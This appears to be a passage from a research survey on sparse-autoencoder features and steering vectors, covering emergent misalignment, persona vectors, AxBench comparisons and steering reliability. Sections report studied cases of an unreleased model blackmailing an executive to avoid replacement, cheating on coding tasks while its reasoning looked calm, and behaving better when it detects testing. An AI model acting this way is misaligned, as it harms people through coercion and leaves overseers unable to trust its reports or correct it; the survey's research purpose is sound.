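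### The missing assistant and the provocative feature

*Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 paper from the same OpenAI group, examines the features whose activation fell after training on bad advice. It reports that many of them concerned answering questions or giving advice. The feature whose activation fell most was active on explanatory text and, in chats, most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply.

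Adding this feature's direction at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. Every other feature that reduced misalignment also made the models more incoherent. Subtracting such features from the original model often caused little misalignment. Bad fine-tuning thus seems to both weaken the model's usual assistant behaviour and strengthen undesirable personas. The two scores don't show whether the corrected models still gave the wrong advice they had been trained to give.

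Ranking features by their change in activation has two drawbacks. It requires a version of the model from before the problem arose, and the features that change most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead use gradients, as in sparse feature circuits, to estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular answer. Let *a* be the activation, ā the average activation over many prompts, *d* the feature's direction, and *g* the gradient of the loss on that answer with respect to *a*. The estimate is

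attribution = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − ā) · *d*)

This approximates how much the loss would rise, and so how much less probable the answer would become, if the component along *d* returned to its average. If *g* · *d* is −0.2 and the component is 3 above average, the attribution is 0.6. A feature scores highly only if it is unusually active and makes the answer more probable. The researchers calculate the score for a bad and a good answer to the same prompt, take the difference, and average it over many pairs.

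One model had been fine-tuned on wrong health information, and another sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. In both, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could change the unwanted behaviour than the top 100 by activation difference.

Of all the features tested, the same one had the largest effect in both cases. Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% in the first case and undesirable endorsement by 40% in the second. The researchers called the feature "provocative" because it was active on heated political argument and steering with it produced aggressive, extreme language. These results could mean that the two faults share an internal cause, or that extreme language makes almost any answer more likely to count as a fault under both grading schemes.

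An independent group has since found similar features in four open-weight models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened those for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with single features raised misalignment rates to up to 62% in aligned models and lowered them almost to their original levels in misaligned models.

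The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the personas come from such stories, but showing that would require training a model without those documents.

### Persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors (Chen et al., August 2025) start from a named trait instead of a dictionary. The method needs only a plain-language description of the trait (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). An automated procedure uses the description to obtain two contrasting groups of activations, and the persona vector is the difference between their means. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait, or subtract it to suppress a personality change introduced by fine-tuning. Later work derived a vector for each extreme of the five standard personality dimensions and found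 that these vectors could be combined by addition.

Wang and colleagues describe a closely related result by Soligo and colleagues, who subtracted the mean activation for aligned answers from the mean for misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models more aligned, including models it was not derived from. This transfer makes it less likely that the vector captured only peculiarities of one training run.

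A dictionary therefore isn't necessary when researchers know the behaviour and can collect examples of it, but it can point to unexpected causes. For example, training a model on wrong advice about car repairs strengthens features for sarcasm. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods, although they did not measure the difference.

### Searching for a hidden objective

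In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a more demanding test in which teams searched a language model for a hidden objective without being told what it was. According to Wang and colleagues, some of the teams used SAEs to identify the objective and trace it to the model's training data.

This goes beyond the persona experiments because the teams used SAEs to find a behaviour they did not know about in advance. But it doesn't establish how much the SAEs contributed. Someone with access to the training data might find the same objective by searching the data for odd patterns, and questioning the model might also reveal it. Isolating the SAEs' contribution would require comparing teams of similar skill, with the same access to the model and its data, and letting only some of them use SAEs.

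### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) applies concept directions to a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then derived a vector for each emotion from the model's activations on those stories.

The researchers tested whether the emotion vectors did more than detect emotional words by using prompts that differed only in a number. In one, a user reported taking a dose of a painkiller and asked for advice. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The vectors also predicted which of two tasks the model would choose, and steering with a positive emotion while the model read an option made the model more likely to choose it.

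The researchers next used a test in which the model, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that it will be replaced and that the executive responsible for replacing it is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. Anthropic says that the released model rarely behaves this way.

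Some effects were harder to predict. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but stronger steering reduced it because the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing nervousness also increased blackmail, so suppressing an unpleasant emotion isn't necessarily safe.

The "desperate" vector also made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly, in some cases while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Subtracting the "calm" vector increased cheating by a similar amount, but with obvious outbursts in the text that would have made the problem easier for a reader to notice.

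Anthropic suggests monitoring such vectors for early signs of misbehaviour. But the vectors represent whatever emotion is relevant to the current passage, so a desperate fictional character could set off an alarm. Anthropic also stresses that the results don't show whether the model feels anything.

### Awareness of being tested

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it does in ordinary use. Developers now report on this in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and safety. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has separate sections on how the model's internal representations changed during training, on probing its awareness of being evaluated, and on suppressing that awareness.

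Transformer's news report *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes the main results. Features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" became stronger during training, and were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. According to one informal account, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0% without steering and roughly 8% with it.

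The ordinary tests may have made the model look safer than it was. That is the obvious interpretation, but a feature for AI safety could also contribute directly to good behaviour, for example by representing what a careful assistant should do. Suppressing it might then make the model behave worse even if awareness of the test played no part. A convincing experiment would suppress features that separate tests from real use but have nothing to do with safety, and compare the effect with that of equally strong changes along unrelated directions.

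Reading concept directions has become a regular part of these assessments. In another system card, Anthropic used feature monitoring to follow up cases in which a model had left out worrying information. According to the 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour but considers the trend worth watching closely. That caution seems justified, since further training could make the model's behaviour depend more on a distinction it now barely uses.

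### Public steering tools

Few members of the public have used feature steering on a commercial model. Golden Gate Claude was available for only a day, and Goodfire's hosted tools for Llama 3, which were closer to a product, ended in February 2026. Before then, *Mind the Coherence Gap* tested Goodfire's Auto Steer method against ordinary prompting and found the method promising, but reported serious difficulty keeping the text coherent.

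The main public alternative is Neuronpedia, a platform for sharing research, with contributions from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and the non-profit EleutherAI. In *Eiffel Tower Llama*, dlouapre recommends it as the best place to start for anyone who wants to try steering a model.

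## Comparisons with prompting, fine-tuning and probes

Most of the case studies compare a steered model with the same model without steering. Developers can also get a behaviour by asking for it in the prompt or fine-tuning the model on examples, and they can detect a concept by training a probe on labelled text. A dictionary is worth training only if it does something better than these methods, or something they can't do.

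*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering vectors, SAEs, prompting and fine-tuning on the same concepts. It scores steering and detection separately, and the methods rank quite differently on the two.

### How AxBench works

Wu and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, applying the activation methods at two layers of each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope, Google's published dictionaries. This should favour SAEs, since every concept supposedly has its own feature, but a wrong label counts against the SAE even if the feature itself is good.

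For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 positive examples by answering ordinary instructions and working the concept into its answers. The 72 negative examples were the Gemma model's answers to other instructions, and the researchers reused them across concepts to save money. The detection test also includes hard negatives, which use a word connected with the concept in a different sense. For the concept of river banks, a hard negative might be a text about a bank that lends money.

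The steering test uses ten instructions per concept from Alpaca-Eval, a public set of user requests. The steered model writes up to 128 tokens for each instruction at each of 14 strengths. A judge model then rates every response 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

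The score is zero if any rating is zero, while ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A perfect answer that leaves out the concept therefore scores zero, as does a text that is full of the concept but ignores the request. This rule also makes averages hard to interpret, since an average of 0.15 could mean that one response in ten scored 1.5 and the rest scored zero. Half the instructions are used to choose the best strength for each concept, and the reported score comes from the other half.

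For prompting, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and this instruction goes before the user's request. The fine-tuned models are trained on the positive examples. One fine-tuning method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices to add to them.

### Two different rankings

The table shows scores averaged over the four layers. The detection score is the probability that a method gives a higher reading to a text with the concept than to one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

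| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (a trained low-rank edit to the activations) | | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2-billion model, 20 concepts) | | 0.676 |
| LoRA | | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
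| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector optimised to produce the positive examples | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | |

Prompting clearly scored highest on the steering test, and its lead was wider on the larger model. It averaged 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while SAEs scored between 0.16 and 0.17 on both.

The gap between SAEs and difference in means is smaller than the gap between SAEs and prompting. When Wu and colleagues compared the methods on each concept separately, counting a tie as half a win, difference in means beat SAEs 58.7% of the time and prompting beat SAEs 94.5% of the time.

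Good detection did not lead to good steering. The linear probe detected concepts as well as difference in means but steered less than half as well, as one might expect, since it tilts its direction to cancel noise. For the SAEs, the researchers also used the labelled examples, instead of Neuronpedia's labels, to pick the feature that best detected each concept. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. The dictionaries therefore contained good detectors for most of these concepts, but Neuronpedia's labels often pointed to the wrong feature.

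ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, trains a single vector for both detection and steering. During training, it takes the inner product of each token's activation with the vector and averages the few highest values. It then adds the vector, scaled by that average, to the activations. The training objective rewards the model for producing the positive examples and penalises the remaining inner products, so the vector has to both detect the concept and make the model express it. ReFT-r1 was the only method adding a single vector that came close to fine-tuning in performance.

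Detection scores near 0.94 may overstate how well any of these methods would detect concepts in natural text. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a detector can score well by picking up differences between the two models' vocabulary. A classifier that only counts words reached 0.914, almost level with the better SAE method, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that counting words exploits statistical biases of this kind. The hard negatives, which GPT-4o-mini also wrote, only partly correct for these biases.

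Performance also drops when the concept is rare, as it usually is in real monitoring. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 texts without the concept, so that only about 1% of the texts contained it, and measured F1, which combines precision and recall. At the first layer they tested, F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.74 for ReFT-r1, from 0.85 to 0.44 for a prompted judge and from 0.77 to 0.28 for SAEs.

AxBench also does not test whether steering toward one concept changes others. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested this and found that features usually respond to only one concept, but steering with a feature often affected many, even in idealised settings. A method can score well on AxBench despite such side effects, as long as the text stays fluent and answers the request.

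### Choosing features by what they do

In the first reply to AxBench, *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that the problem was the choice of features. They distinguished input features, which respond to a recognisable pattern in the text, from output features, which have a recognisable effect on what the model writes. They scored every feature for each role and found that few scored highly on both. Someone who steers by the usual labels will therefore mostly pick input features. When they discarded features with low output scores, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with supervised methods.

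*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* looked at whole dictionaries instead of single features. The researchers trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured each SAE's interpretability with SAEBench and its steering with AxBench. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.3. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

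The same researchers also proposed selecting features by how much the model's next-token probabilities change when a feature is strengthened. This improved steering scores by about half compared with Arad and colleagues' output score. Among the selected features, interpretability no longer correlated with steering. An interpretable dictionary is therefore slightly more likely to steer well than an uninterpretable one, but interpretability gives no further advantage once someone has tested what the features do.

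Jørgensen and Hansen came to a more favourable conclusion. They used Stack Exchange tags to label features in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, and dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores. They then kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag from each of eleven forums. They tried 20 steering strengths for each feature and chose the best by cross-validation. On several forums, average steering scores were about the same as AxBench's score for LoRA.

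Some of this improvement comes from better features, not just better labels. Jørgensen and Hansen's selected features still steered better than randomly chosen ones, even with the original Neuronpedia labels. Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, which fits poorly with Arad and colleagues' account. One possible explanation is that a feature that agrees closely with a tag across whole posts represents the topic, while many of Neuronpedia's labels describe single tokens.

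The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it sounds because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA on theirs. Prompting also scored clearly higher on their concepts than on AxBench's, so topics such as "baseball" are probably easier for any method, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too.

### What the replies concede

It is partly right to object that supervised selection gives up the main advantage of SAEs, since anyone with labelled examples can compute a difference in means. The replies show that dictionaries contain directions that steer much better than AxBench suggested, but not that a dictionary is the best way to find such a direction when examples are available. Showing that would require giving ReFT-r1 or difference in means the same tagged posts and testing all of the methods on the same concepts.

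This objection applies less to the output-based criteria, because they test a feature's effect on the model without labelled examples of a concept. But they only identify features that have some effect, so the user still needs a trustworthy label to know which of them produces the wanted concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen's method starts with the features and reports the tags that fit them best, so its scores cover concepts that the dictionary represents well. A developer usually starts with a concept instead, and the dictionary may have no good feature for it.

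None of the replies beat prompting. In Jørgensen and Hansen's tests, steering included the requested concept almost as often as prompting did, but its overall score was still lower. The score's only other components are fluency and instruction-following, so the remaining difference must come mainly from those. This supports their description of feature steering as "controlled damage".

They also consider prompting a somewhat unfair baseline, because developers train models to follow instructions. This objection matters to a scientist testing whether a feature's label is accurate, and much less to a developer choosing a tool. But prompting has practical weaknesses that AxBench doesn't measure. For example, users can sometimes override an instruction, and a prompt doesn't show what changed inside the model.

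The judge is another source of doubt. Jørgensen and Hansen found several responses that matched or nearly matched the requested topic but got a concept rating of zero. A small trial with Danish students suggested that people would rate some responses more generously, but it gave no clear evidence that the judge favours one method over another. So the absolute scores may be too low, but there is little reason to think the ranking is wrong.

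### How much depends on the way a vector is estimated

A steering method combines a form of intervention, such as adding a vector at one layer, with a procedure for estimating the vector. In AxBench, difference in means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 use the same form of intervention, layers and training examples, so their scores give a fairly clean comparison of the estimation procedures. Difference in means scored 0.239, the linear probe 0.098 and ReFT-r1 0.543. A low score for one vector is therefore weak evidence against adding vectors in general.

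Vectors trained since then seem to have come closer to prompting. Wizwand's *Concept Steering on AXBENCH D_L20^G9B* (2026), a leaderboard of published results for one layer of the larger model, lists a score of 0.905 for a vector trained with a preference objective and 1.079 for prompting. Its figures for LoReFT and difference in means agree with Wu and colleagues' paper. For SAEs it lists 0.546, against 0.191 in that paper, presumably because a later study selected the features differently. These numbers are second-hand and cover a single layer, but they suggest that much of the original gap came from the estimation procedure.

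Part of the remaining gap may arise because a fixed vector is applied with the same strength at every position, while a prompt can affect each token differently. *Steer Like the LLM* trains a method to imitate the changes that a prompt causes in the activations, estimating a separate strength for each position. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* addresses the strength in another way. Earlier methods usually trained only the direction and used a constant strength chosen by hand. Some recent methods vary the strength during training, which improves the results and makes them less variable.

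One reason to keep improving steering vectors is that they need little computation and storage. *On representation steering* estimates that adding one to a typical model with 7 billion parameters increases computation by about 0.0002%. A rank-8 LoRA update at one layer stores 16 times as many numbers as a vector, but it is still tiny. A prompt needs no training, but its tokens take computation to process and use up room in the context.

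Better training doesn't necessarily make a vector more informative about the model. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that behaviour alone can't determine a unique steering vector, because large families of vectors produce indistinguishable results. The earlier token with output weights (0.5, −0.2) shows why. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the token's logit by 0.5. Adding (1.4, 1) does too, because 0.5 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.5, although the two vectors are about 36 degrees apart. Optimising this logit alone therefore wouldn't favour either vector. Real models have many output tokens, but they also have thousands of dimensions, some of which barely affect later layers.

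Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested whether successful steering vectors contain the dictionary features that match their concepts. For 950 concepts, including AxBench's, he broke down vectors from four methods into SAE features at five layers of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was no better than chance. Shukla takes this as evidence that steering vectors don't encode the concepts, but the dictionary could equally be at fault. AxBench found that the feature labeled with a concept is often a poor detector of it, so failing to recover that feature is weak evidence about what the vector encodes.

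Difference in means remains a common choice for researchers who only need a working steering vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses it on the grounds that SAE steering is harder to evaluate and has shown no clear advantage in comparable settings.

### Probes on features and probes on activations

A linear probe on the raw activations is the obvious alternative to a dictionary for detection. A classifier that uses a few SAE features might work better when labelled data are scarce or misleading, because it has fewer ways to fit irrelevant details.

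Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on SAE features in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 classification datasets. They concentrated on difficult conditions in which the features might help, such as few examples, very unequal class sizes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. The SAE probes outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to the set of available methods and choosing among these for each dataset did not consistently improve results. SAE features also seemed useful for finding spurious correlations and mislabelled data, but simple methods without an SAE gave similar results.

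Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a similar result in March 2025. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training data. Linear probes on the activations did very well, while probes on a small number of SAE features did worse, particularly on the unfamiliar prompts. Training an SAE on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, though it did not call them useless.

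One reason for these results could be that some information about harmful intent is in the reconstruction error, where no selection of features can recover it. The argument that fewer features should generalise better also depends on features responding to the same concept in new kinds of text. Tests of feature labels across scripts and wordings had already put this in doubt.

These tests cover detection by supervised classifiers, where the probe gets exactly the labels it needs. They aren't evidence against using SAEs to find out what a probe has learned. But they do apply to a company that wants to flag dangerous requests, because it usually knows what it is looking for and can collect examples.

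### Recursive feature machines

A more recent method uses labels too but doesn't assume that a concept depends linearly on the activation. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, train a recursive feature machine (RFM) at each layer, using as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. The RFM alternates between two steps:

1. It fits a predictor that scores a new activation by its similarity to the training examples. Similarity falls with distance, and a matrix *M* determines how much each direction counts towards the distance.
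2. It computes the gradient of the predictor at every training activation, multiplies each gradient by its own transpose, and averages the results. The average is the new *M*.

Directions that affect the prediction count for more in the next round. After several rounds, the top eigenvector of *M* becomes the concept direction.

Averaging these products instead of the gradients makes it possible to find concepts with a nonlinear pattern. Suppose the gradient is (2, 0) at one activation and (−2, 0) at another, as it would be if the concept were present only in the middle of a range. The average gradient is zero, so neither coordinate seems to matter, but the average product has a 4 in the first diagonal position and zeros elsewhere, which shows that the first coordinate is relevant. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so a researcher has to determine separately which way to push when steering.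 Beaglehole and colleagues steer by adding the direction found for each layer to that layer's activations. They combine concepts by adding their vectors, for example to get dishonest answers in Shakespearean English.

To monitor a model, they combine the readings from all its layers in a final classifier. The table shows how accurately detectors that read Llama 3.1 8B's activations identify hallucinations (false or invented statements) on three tests.

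| Detector | HaluEval | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM at every layer and for the final step | 93.8% | 68.4% | 64.5% |
| Logistic regression throughout | 93.5% | 61.4% | 66.7% |
| Linear regression throughout | 92.9% | 66.1% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 65.2% | 66.9% | 46.2% |

The detectors beat GPT-4o by a wide margin on two of the tests, although GPT-4o is much larger than the model whose activations they read. The comparison favours the detectors, because they were trained on labelled examples from the same benchmarks, while GPT-4o only received a prompt. On FAVA, where the margin of error is about four percentage points, the difference between RFM and GPT-4o could be due to chance. On a test of truthfulness, the method beat GPT-4o when applied to the 70-billion-parameter Llama but not to the smaller one.

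The RFM has only a small advantage over ordinary linear methods. It beat logistic regression by 0.3 points on HaluEval but did slightly worse on HaluEval-Wild, which has only 50 test examples. Combining layers seems to matter about as much as the nonlinear predictor. On HaluEval, the RFM scored 91.6% with the best single layer and 93.8% with all of them.

*Science* published a later version in February 2026 as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. It extends the steering tests to 512 concepts and reports that newer and larger models were easier to steer. Concept directions also transferred between human languages, and steering sometimes improved a model's performance more than standard prompting did.

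This result can be consistent with AxBench, in which steering fell further behind prompting on the larger model, because a larger model could easily become more responsive to both. The studies also used different methods. The *Science* study estimated its directions differently, added them at every layer, and tested whether a concept could be steered at all. AxBench changed one layer and also required the response to stay fluent and answer an unrelated request.

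*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) treats RFM as one of five ways to extract a concept vector that can be swapped without changing the rest of the steering system. The other four are difference in means, PCA, linear regression and logistic regression. Comparing all five with AxBench's evaluation setup would show how much RFM's nonlinear step contributes to steering.

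### Discovering concepts that nobody specified

In every comparison so far, the researcher already had a name for the concept. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues argued that SAEs should be expected to lose such comparisons. Someone who can name a concept can train a method for exactly that concept, but an SAE's dictionary also offers candidate concepts that nobody had named beforehand, such as OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature.

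Movva, Peng and colleagues measured the benefit in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025). Their task is to find which properties of texts predict an outcome, such as which properties of news headlines predict how many readers click on them. They train an SAE on embeddings of the texts and select the features that best predict the outcome. A language model then describes each selected feature in words, producing a hypothesis such as "headlines that mention a surprise get more clicks".

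The hypotheses need a separate test because a search through many features will find some that seem related to the outcome only by chance. If 1,000 features were unrelated to the outcome, about 50 would still pass a significance test at the usual 5% level. The researchers therefore had a language model mark which new texts fit each description, and checked whether fitting the description predicted the outcome.

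On artificial datasets with known answers, the method scored at least 0.06 higher in F1 than its competitors at recovering the right hypotheses. On real datasets, it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings. It needed between a tenth and a hundredth of the computation of recent methods that ask a language model to propose hypotheses directly. Some of the findings were new even for well-studied questions, such as how Republican and Democratic speeches in Congress differ.

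This is much stronger evidence of usefulness than a convincing label, because the method's predictions could have failed. However, the SAE analysed document embeddings, and the discoveries were about headlines and speeches. A newly discovered concept in a language model's own computation is harder to check, because there is usually no outcome, like a click, to predict.

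## Stress tests of steering reliability

Benchmarks such as AxBench give each steering method an average score, which can hide inputs on which the method does nothing or does the opposite of what the operator wanted. Anyone who relies on a steering vector needs to know whether it shifts the model's behaviour in the right direction on each input, whether it still works when the prompt changes, whether its effect grows predictably with its strength, and whether it leaves other behaviour alone.

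### Inputs on which steering works backwards

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive activation addition on two chat models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen 1.5 (14 billion). They used 40 datasets of two-option questions about traits such as sycophancy and corrigibility. For each question, they calculated the logit of the answer that shows the trait minus the logit of the other answer, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. The slope of a line fitted to these differences measures how steerable the question is. The table shows two invented questions that respond in opposite ways.

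| | Strength −1 | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Question 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |

The average slope is positive, so the vector looks mildly effective, but on one of the two questions it makes the wanted answer less likely. In several of the real datasets, the slope was negative on almost half of the inputs. The slopes varied widely between inputs for every trait.

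The format of the questions explains part of the variation. Tan and colleagues balanced the training data so that "A" and "B" were equally often the answer that showed the trait. The models were still easier to steer towards one letter than the other, and the favoured letter depended on the dataset. It was "B" for one corrigibility dataset and "A" for one about a model's awareness of being a language model. The same vector can evidently affect later layers differently depending on which letter is correct. Biases of this kind accounted for much of the variation in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

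Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used a simpler measure on 36 datasets of the same kind. They added each vector to the Llama model at a strength of 1 and checked whether the gap between the two logits moved in the intended direction. It moved in the opposite direction for about a third of all inputs, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

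### Warning signs in the training data

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how reliable a steering vector will be. One is how closely the differences between paired activations align with their average, which is the steering vector. Suppose one trait's pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), and another's give (3, 4) and (3, −4). Both traits get the same steering vector, (3, 0), but its cosine with each difference is 0.95 for the first trait and only 0.6 for the second. Traits with higher cosines had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that steering shifted in the wrong direction.

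The other property is how well the vector separates the two groups of training activations. Braun and colleagues measured this by projecting the activations onto the line through the two group means and dividing the gap between the means by the typical spread within a group. Steering was less reliable when the groups overlapped a lot. The two measures are correlated, so they partly reflect the same fact, that only some traits correspond to a fairly consistent direction in this model.

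Collecting more examples would rarely make a steering vector more reliable. In the thesis that expands on this work, Braun compared vectors computed from random subsets of the data with one computed from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity was already above 0.95 with 150 pairs, and the reliability tests used 250. An unreliable vector is therefore usually a good estimate of an average that fits many individual inputs badly.

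Changing the training prompts didn't help much either. Braun and colleagues tried seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer itself. Vectors trained on the same questions with different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but they steered about equally well on average. Evidently, quite different vectors can produce similar behaviour, as Venkatesh and Kurapath argued on theoretical grounds.

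Both predictors take little compute, and developers could use them to rule out the worst vectors before deployment. But the evidence comes from one 2023 model answering multiple-choice questions, so the predictors still need testing on newer models and on free text.

### New prompts and new models

Operators often extract a steering vector from one kind of prompt and use it on another. Tan and colleagues simulated this by adding instructions to show or suppress the trait, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Traits that were easy to steer on the original prompts were mostly easy to steer on the altered ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But on average, the vectors worked less well on the altered prompts.

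They also transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is inconvenient, because developers mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show.

Largely the same traits were easy to steer in both models (the rank correlation was 0.77), and Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. A steering method may still work better in some models than in others. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three other methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, whereas the original studies had covered only a few models each.

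One of these methods, DoLa, aims to make answers more factual by contrasting the model's final token probabilities with those computed from an earlier layer. On a truthfulness test, it raised the accuracy of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama from 26% to 32%. It produced little or no improvement in most of the other models and lowered the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2 from 44% to 39%.

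The other two methods try to replace the worked examples in a prompt. For example, a prompt might list five countries with their capitals so that the model can complete a sixth pair. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on such prompts, and the experimenter adds it to the activation on a prompt with no examples. A task vector is an activation recorded on a prompt with examples, and the experimenter substitutes it for the activation on a prompt without them. If the method works, the model does the task as though it had seen the examples. The table shows how often this happened across all combinations of a model and one of eleven tasks.

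| Method | At least 50% of the accuracy with five examples | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even the better figures are optimistic, because Da Silva and colleagues took the highest score over all layers and settings. They tested function vectors on only 50 word pairs per task, so some of those highest scores will have been partly luck. Task vectors did work reasonably well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters.

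The design of function vectors assumes that a few attention heads carry the task. In one Mistral model, the vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. The researchers found no clear architectural pattern to explain which models responded.

These methods encode tasks rather than concepts, and DoLa doesn't add a vector, so the results are only indirect evidence about SAE features or mean differences. The results are also compatible with Tan and colleagues' correlation, since the same traits can be easiest to steer in two models even if steering works much better in one of them. Success in one model is weak evidence of success in another, so each model needs its own test.

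### A label that fits only some strengths

Researchers usually label an SAE feature from the texts that activate it most, then check the label by steering with the feature at one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that this check covers too little. They vary the strength in both directions, steer with several features together, and compare the results with random directions that change the activation by the same amount.

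Their main example is a feature in the small chat model Qwen3-1.7B. It was most active on answers in which the model denied having an inner life, which typically began "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They therefore labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". If the label also described the feature's effect, strengthening it should produce more disclaimers. They asked eight questions such as "Are you sentient?" twelve times each at five strengths:

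| Steering strength | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% |
| −500 | 72.9% |
| 0 | 87.5% |
| +500 | 34.4% |
| +1000 | 0% |

Weakening the feature removed the disclaimers, as expected from its label, but so did strengthening it. At +500, the model wrote like a philosopher pondering the nature of thought. Introspective expressions rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. The label correctly describes the text on which the feature is active, but not the effect of strengthening it.

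Some of this change was damage to the text. At +500, only 12 of the 96 answers had a normal variety of words and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A standard automatic check, which looks for very short answers and for a word or character repeated many times in a row, flagged none of them. Studies that rely on such checks may have counted repetitive text as successful steering.

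Weakening a feature in Gemma 2 2B gives a cleaner example. The feature's label also mentioned self-disclaimers, and weakening it reduced them from 97% of answers to 61%, as expected. But the model also referred to itself as "we" in every answer, up from 6%, which nothing in the label suggested. These answers were about as varied as unsteered text.

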